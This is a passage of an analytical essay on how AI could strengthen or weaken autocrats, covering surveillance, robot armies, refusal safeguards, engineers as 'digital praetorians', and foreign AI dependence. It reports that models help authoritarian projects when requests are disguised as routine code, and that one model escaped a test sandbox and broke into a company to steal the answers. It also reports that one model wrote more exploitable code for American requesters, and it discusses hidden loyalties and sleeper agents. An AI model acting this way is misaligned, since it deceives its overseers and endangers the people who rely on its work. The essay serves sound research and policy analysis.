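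Evidence from present-day drones can't settle this disagreement. Steckler's examples show that armies can take decades to adopt tools that already work, while Forethought assumes that much more capable AI will change how fast armies adopt them. A small autocracy could buy autonomous weapons for a few guard units long before a large army had reorganised itself around them.

### The last mile in Iran

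The "last-mile problem" that Lian describes, that people still have to act on what surveillance finds, applies to protesters as well as to generals.

Software can sometimes do part of the police's work. China's covid health codes, for example, could stop someone from travelling without the police having to arrest him. But this worked best against individuals. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how a system built to identify individuals struggled to contain the crowds that protested in many cities in November 2022.

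After the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, Iran's government installed street cameras that used AI to detect women who broke the rules on wearing the hijab, but many women kept breaking the rules. In January 2026, millions of people across all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

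The cameras did not prevent the uprising, but surveillance may still reduce protest. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) describes a study suggesting that fewer people protest when public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance tools. It also quotes an MIT economist who says that autocracies may come to look less violent if technology discourages unrest before it starts. Surveillance could deter small protests without preventing a mass uprising, because a person has good reason to fear a camera in a crowd of fifty but less reason in a crowd so large that the police can't arrest everyone they identify.

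Iran is weaker evidence for Lian's other point, that enforcers may shirk or defect. Some may have done so, but enough obeyed to keep the regime in power. The government may have used foreign militias because it doubted its own men, or only because it wanted more men. The need for human enforcers did not prevent a massacre. A regime with obedient robots could have done the same without having to find willing men.

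Robots would make the most difference where soldiers refuse to shoot, as they did in Romania in 1989. Croissant and colleagues studied 40 mass protests. In 21 of them, the army refused to use large-scale force, sided with the crowd or staged a coup, and the ruler lost power within a year in 19 of those cases. In the other 19 protests, the army used such force, and the ruler still lost power in 12, or 63 percent. If obedient machines had protected rulers as well as obedient armies did, roughly 13 of the 21 rulers would still have fallen, and the machines would have saved about six.

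The real number could be higher, because other members of the regime pushed the ruler out after several crackdowns, and a ruler with a robot army would need those people less. It could also be lower if soldiers tend to refuse orders when the crowd is already too strong to defeat. A robot army also can't make a frightened population go to work. Forethought suggests that AI workers could eventually make strikes ineffective too, but that would require automating much of the economy as well as the army.

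### Rules, refusals and rival suppliers

Forethought proposes safeguards, mainly for democracies: AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, laws and contracts that limit what governments may do with AI, and several independent suppliers and overseers.

Under Forethought's proposed rules, no single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officers or need several officials' approval, and a court might be able to veto them. Forethought more tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to deal with any domestic revolt.

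Forethought admits that such rules are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may disagree about what the law requires, and some steps towards a coup may be legal. A dictator can get around the rules more easily by changing the law. On the day Hafez al-Assad died, Syria's authorities lowered the minimum age for a president so that his son could take office. An AI trained to obey Syrian law would have accepted the change.

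An elected leader could also try to repeal the rules. Forethought replies that other powerful people would have reason to resist, and that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The second point is persuasive, since a rule can remove an easy opportunity even if it wouldn't stop someone determined to seize power. The first is weaker, since powerful people did not prevent China from ending its presidential term limits. A rule against commanding too many robots would need defenders with forces of their own.

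AI that refuses unlawful orders would preserve something like a soldier's ability to say no. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios, such as building a surveillance system to suppress dissent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

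But when Hall framed a task as a routine change to computer code, all five models almost always complied, even though the code plainly served an authoritarian project. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgements. Newer models have since replaced several of the five, so the exact rates matter less than the gap between direct and disguised requests. Human officials also help with projects they might oppose if they saw the whole plan.

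A ruler can choose the model that refuses least. Forethought also warns that further training could make a model act against its original rules. Refusal is therefore a better safeguard against a president who has to use a supplier's model unchanged than against a ruler who can retrain it.

There are also objections to making AI refuse at all. Hall notes that the same request can be part of ordinary administration or of repression, depending on circumstances unknown to the model. Commanders may not trust a weapon that decides which orders are legal, particularly in war. And if an AI company writes the rules, it gains power over an elected government. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions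 of the United States military".

Buying military AI from several suppliers resembles counterbalancing, since no single system would control all the weapons. But it can also give a leader more chances to find a system that obeys. Suppose a president orders robots to surround the parliament, and each supplier's system has a 70 percent chance of refusing. If the systems decide independently, the chance that at least one obeys rises from 30 percent with one supplier to 66 percent with three. The extra suppliers therefore help restrain him only if the robots that refuse would stop the ones that obey. De Bruin's research on parallel forces suggests that they might, and that this could lead to war.

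The suppliers also have to be separate in practice. If they all used the same company's AI to design their weapons, the weapons might share the same faults. Independent overseers, such as legislative committees, courts and outside auditors, could check for this, but only if the government gave them access to secret military systems. Each additional person with access could leak or misuse what they learned, but Forethought considers it more dangerous to let one person control such capabilities.

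Forethought also suggests giving people a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, so that shutting them down would not rely on the AI's own judgement. The switch would offer no protection against the ruler if he held it himself. If he gave it to a court or a council of generals, he would again depend on people who could leave him defenceless.

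## The people who build and run the machines

Even a ruler who personally controls the off-switch for his robots needs people to build and repair it. He also needs people to train his AI systems, connect them to government databases and correct their mistakes. Gunitsky and Schneier argue that for the foreseeable future this work will take a small staff of engineers and data scientists, and that a ruler who automates his officials' work will depend on this staff instead of the officials. They call these people "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected Roman emperors and sometimes overthrew them.

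A ruler can usually tell whether a general has captured a town, but he probably can't judge an engineer's code, so engineers can shape what he sees without his noticing. Suppose a system gives every officer a risk score from 0 to 100 and reports everyone above 80. An engineer could take a friend who scored 85 off the list by raising the threshold to 90, and the ruler might conclude from the shorter list that his officers had become more loyal. Given the calibration dilemma that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, the engineer could plausibly say that he raised the threshold to protect loyal officers from false alarms.

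Ordinary faults give saboteurs cover too. If a system breaks down ten times a year by accident and once because an engineer sabotaged it, a ruler who punished his engineers after every breakdown would mostly punish honest people, and the best of them would look for work elsewhere.

Gunitsky and Schneier imagine another crisis like the Wagner mutiny of 2023, when Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler may rely on software that sorts intercepted messages, camera feeds and regional reports. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay its alerts by a few hours. They would find it hard to hide a column of armed vehicles on a main road, because governors and drivers could report it by phone, but the ruler might have no way of discovering a plot among a few officers without the software.

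### Guards without weapons

The Praetorian Guard began as the emperor's protection, but Gunitsky writes that by the second century it was auctioning the empire to the highest bidder. It did so in 193, after guardsmen murdered the emperor Pertinax. The winner, Didius Julianus, ruled for about nine weeks before Septimius Severus marched on Rome with a larger army and took the throne.

Engineers can hide a plot from the ruler, but they do not command troops. They need soldiers to remove him, so they have to approach an officer who may report them. The last-mile problem that Lian describes therefore limits the engineers' power as well as the ruler's. The ruler can also have two policemen arrest an engineer, whereas moving against a general may provoke a coup.

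Gunitsky and Schneier's better example is Nero. The Guard brought him down in 68 by abandoning him for a rival, Galba, and didn't have to kill him. Engineers could also do great harm by doing nothing. But a ruler whose engineers desert him still has the armed protection that Nero lost.

If robots guard the ruler, the people who maintain them pose a threat much like that of human guards, because they might be able to disable the robots. The danger therefore depends on which jobs the ruler has automated. He has far more to fear from the engineers behind an automated palace guard than from those behind an AI tax auditor.

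Engineers who helped a challenger would also face the commitment problem. The Praetorian Guard deserted Nero for a large bonus promised in Galba's name. Galba refused to pay it, and within months guardsmen killed him. If a new ruler cheated the engineers, they could damage his systems, but they could not kill him as the guardsmen killed Galba.

### What Russia offered its programmers

Russia's treatment of its IT workers in 2022 is Gunitsky and Schneier's main evidence that technical staff have bargaining power. The Moscow Times' *Russia plays tug of war* (2022) reports that after the invasion of Ukraine on February 24, about 13 percent of the country's IT workers went abroad in a month, and that as many as 70,000 more might leave by the end of April. One machine learning engineer at Yandex, a Russian technology company, bought tickets to Yerevan because he was afraid of being sent to fight.

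The government responded quickly with money and exemptions. The President of Russia's *Executive Order on measures to boost IT industry in Russia* (2022), signed on March 2, provided for loans to IT firms at under 3 percent, a zero profit tax rate, and funds to raise their workers' pay and improve their housing. On the same day, according to digital.tatarstan.ru's *The Russian government announces new measures to support the IT industry* (2022), Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced a three-year break from inspections, cheap mortgages for employees and deferment of military service. IT workers also received exemptions when Putin ordered a mobilisation that September.

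These concessions covered far more people than a government needs to run its surveillance systems. Gunitsky and Schneier reply that a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need and can't train replacements quickly, so it has to keep the whole pool.

Some of the measures have simpler explanations. The order's stated aim is faster growth of the industry, and the government had been cutting the industry's taxes before the war, as Vikharev (2022) notes in *Review of new benefits for the IT sector from Versus.Legal*. *Emergency benefits for the IT sector*, a commentary by the law firm Nordic Star, presents the package as a way to avoid a slowdown under sanctions. The tax benefits also went to companies that developed mobile apps or earned money from online advertising. A government trying only to protect its surveillance would have had no reason to include them.

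The Russian government was worried about IT workers leaving the country. Mitchell (2022), in *The Russians Are Coming*, quotes a presentation from the Duma, the lower house of parliament, that listed stopping "the outflow of personnel" as the top priority. The draft deferment for IT workers addressed one of the main reasons for leaving, but it also tied them to their jobs. AFP's *Russia 'postpones' military service for IT specialists* (2022) reports that it covered men aged 27 and under who had a degree and at least a year's experience at an IT company, and that employers had to apply on their behalf. Mishustin said it would last only while they worked for Russian IT companies, according to NEWS.am, so a young programmer who resigned could lose his protection from the draft.

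The episode is good evidence that programmers were hard to replace and could win concessions because they could leave, but much weaker evidence that they could threaten Putin. A programmer who has moved to Yerevan can't alter what the president sees, and none of these measures shows that the government feared betrayal by the programmers who stayed.

### The price of an engineer

Selectorate theory helps explain why the number of people who could replace the engineers matters so much. In the simplified formula used earlier, with revenue of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, ten supporters from a pool of 20 cost the ruler about 18. If machines replaced eight of the ten, the ruler would need only two supporters.

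| People the ruler needs (*W*) | People who could do the work (*S*) | Each gets | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 9.1 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 2 | 50.0 | 100 |

If 20 people can still do the two remaining jobs, automation cuts the total the ruler pays from about 18 to about 11, even though each of the two earns three times as much as before. If only four people can do them, he saves nothing. If only the two who hold the jobs can do them, they risk nothing by changing sides, and he has to pay out his entire revenue of 100. One spare engineer would reduce that to 25, which gives a ruler a strong reason to keep a large pool of programmers in the country even if he employs very few of them.

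The last row exaggerates what real engineers could demand. In the formula, losing one essential supporter is enough to bring the ruler down, but engineers without troops are seldom that dangerous. The row also applies only if the ruler no longer needs the other eight people. If he uses AI only to watch his ten generals, he has to pay them as well as the engineers. Twelve essential people from a pool of 22 would cost him about 20, slightly more than he paid before he bought the software.

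Better AI could make the engineers easier to replace. If an AI system can explain and repair an expert's code, a less experienced programmer can take over when the expert leaves, so *S* grows. The system could also check the experts' work for sabotage, though the ruler would have to trust whoever ran the checks.

AI might eventually take over the work of building and running these systems. Forethought describes a scenario in which an AI company replaces its senior engineers with AI. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced in the summer of 2026 that AI systems would soon be fully autonomous. If that happens, the people who do this work now, the digital praetorians, will have power only during the transition.

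But a ruler who dismissed his engineers would also lose the people best able to notice when a system did something he had not intended. Schneier (2026) recounts in *Essays* that in July 2026 OpenAI asked an unreleased model to attempt a hacking test inside an isolated environment. The model got out onto the internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. It completed the task, but in a way its developers had tried to prevent. If a ruler told such a system to stop all plots against him, it might do so in ways he did not want.

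### New elites who owe everything to the ruler

Kaire, a political scientist who studies how autocracies adapt to economic change, suggests that the AI industry could strengthen a ruler against his inner circle. New sources of wealth give him a chance to bring in new allies. If their success depends on their relationship with him, they can become another base of support, so he has less need to satisfy the party officials and officers who supported him before.

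Kaire's main case is China. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, which gives Xi's inner circle closer oversight of AI. The state has promoted AI companies that follow Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent technology entrepreneurs. Kaire says nobody knows yet how much these steps have changed Xi's position. They can hardly explain most of his power over the old elite, since China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, years before the current AI boom.

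Gunitsky and Schneier see technologists as a danger to the ruler, while Kaire sees them as possible supporters. Both could be right, because an engineer and the owner of an AI company may have very different prospects under a new ruler. The owner of a company that grew on government contracts and official favour might lose everything if Xi fell, so the loyalty norm gives him a reason to support Xi. But an engineer who understands a system any ruler would need can expect to keep his job.

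Wealth can also make a supporter less dependent over time. In Sudan, Hemedti's gold made him less dependent on Bashir, whom he later helped overthrow. Even in China, as Gunitsky points out, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the most advanced AI models, not the party or the state. These companies have no armies, and the state can arrest their owners. But if a company came to earn most of its money abroad, or if the government could not easily replace its models, its owner would have less reason to fear losing Xi's favour.

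### Renting AI from another country

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI and have to rent it from abroad. The United Arab Emirates, one of the richest of these, plans to move half of its government's operations to AI agents. Its flagship AI project is a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi, built with OpenAI. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, will operate it. Gunitsky concludes that the digital praetorians of a Gulf monarchy would answer partly to the US government.

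In June 2026, the US government showed how suddenly it can withdraw access to AI models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from using them, after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Schneier explains that Anthropic had no way to tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off both models for everyone. The company called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

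The order wasn't aimed at any dictator, and it covered only two models, so governments could have kept using older models or those of other companies. But a ruler can lose access without being the target. An 18-day interruption would be a nuisance if he used the AI to process building permits, but if he used it to run his palace guard, he might be overthrown on the first night.

Foreign guards are an old form of coup-proofing. Gunitsky recalls that in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid the company of Erik Prince, an American security contractor, half a billion dollars to raise a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. Renting foreign AI has some of the same attractions. An American engineer, like a foreign soldier, has no faction in Abu Dhabi, but his company must obey American law.

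A foreign government can gain more from threatening to cut off a ruler's AI than from doing it. A ruler who fears a cut-off may give way on an arms deal or an oil price, but once it happens he has every reason to change suppliers. He is in a better position if he can choose between several suppliers, just as he is if he has a spare engineer. The UAE government has many partners for its AI plan, but they offer little protection if most of them rely on models that the same foreign government controls.

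Cutting off a model also doesn't undo the work it has already done. In some cases of surveillance and repression, systems built with Anthropic's Claude models kept running locally after the company revoked access, according to a summary of its findings quoted in *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (Schneier, 2026). A ruler can therefore prepare for a cut-off by running as much as possible on his own computers, or by using models that anyone can download. He then depends on his own engineers to maintain them, which he may have hoped to avoid by renting.

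### Hidden loyalties

A downloaded model may still favour the interests of the people or the country that made it. Hirundo, an AI company whose results Schneier quotes, tested Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese model that writes software. The model was 19 percent more likely to produce an app that could be hacked when the request came from an American defence contractor than when it came from a Chinese one. Asking for secure code did not solve the problem. Hirundo blames the model's political alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and says removing it closed the gap. The results don't show that anyone intended this, but a customer who received the faulty software would be just as exposed if no one did.

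Forethought worries about a deliberate version of this, in which developers give an AI system a hidden loyalty to themselves or someone else. Like a human spy, the system would appear to serve its owner while working for another person. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are the most likely to try this, though government officials and foreign powers might too. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them.

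If military robots were loyal to their developers rather than to the ruler, the developers would have troops, and the comparison with the Praetorian Guard would be almost exact. Unlike Roman guardsmen, the robots would not have to talk to one another about changing sides, so the ruler's informers would have nothing to overhear. This is a future danger, because it requires AI far more capable than today's and a government that gives it control of weapons.

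Forethought recommends that independent experts examine AI systems for hidden loyalties, but warns that they may find little if the developer's technology is far ahead of theirs. A dictator could hire such experts before trusting robots to guard him. But they would need enough skill to find what the developers had hidden, and he would have to trust them if they said the robots were safe.
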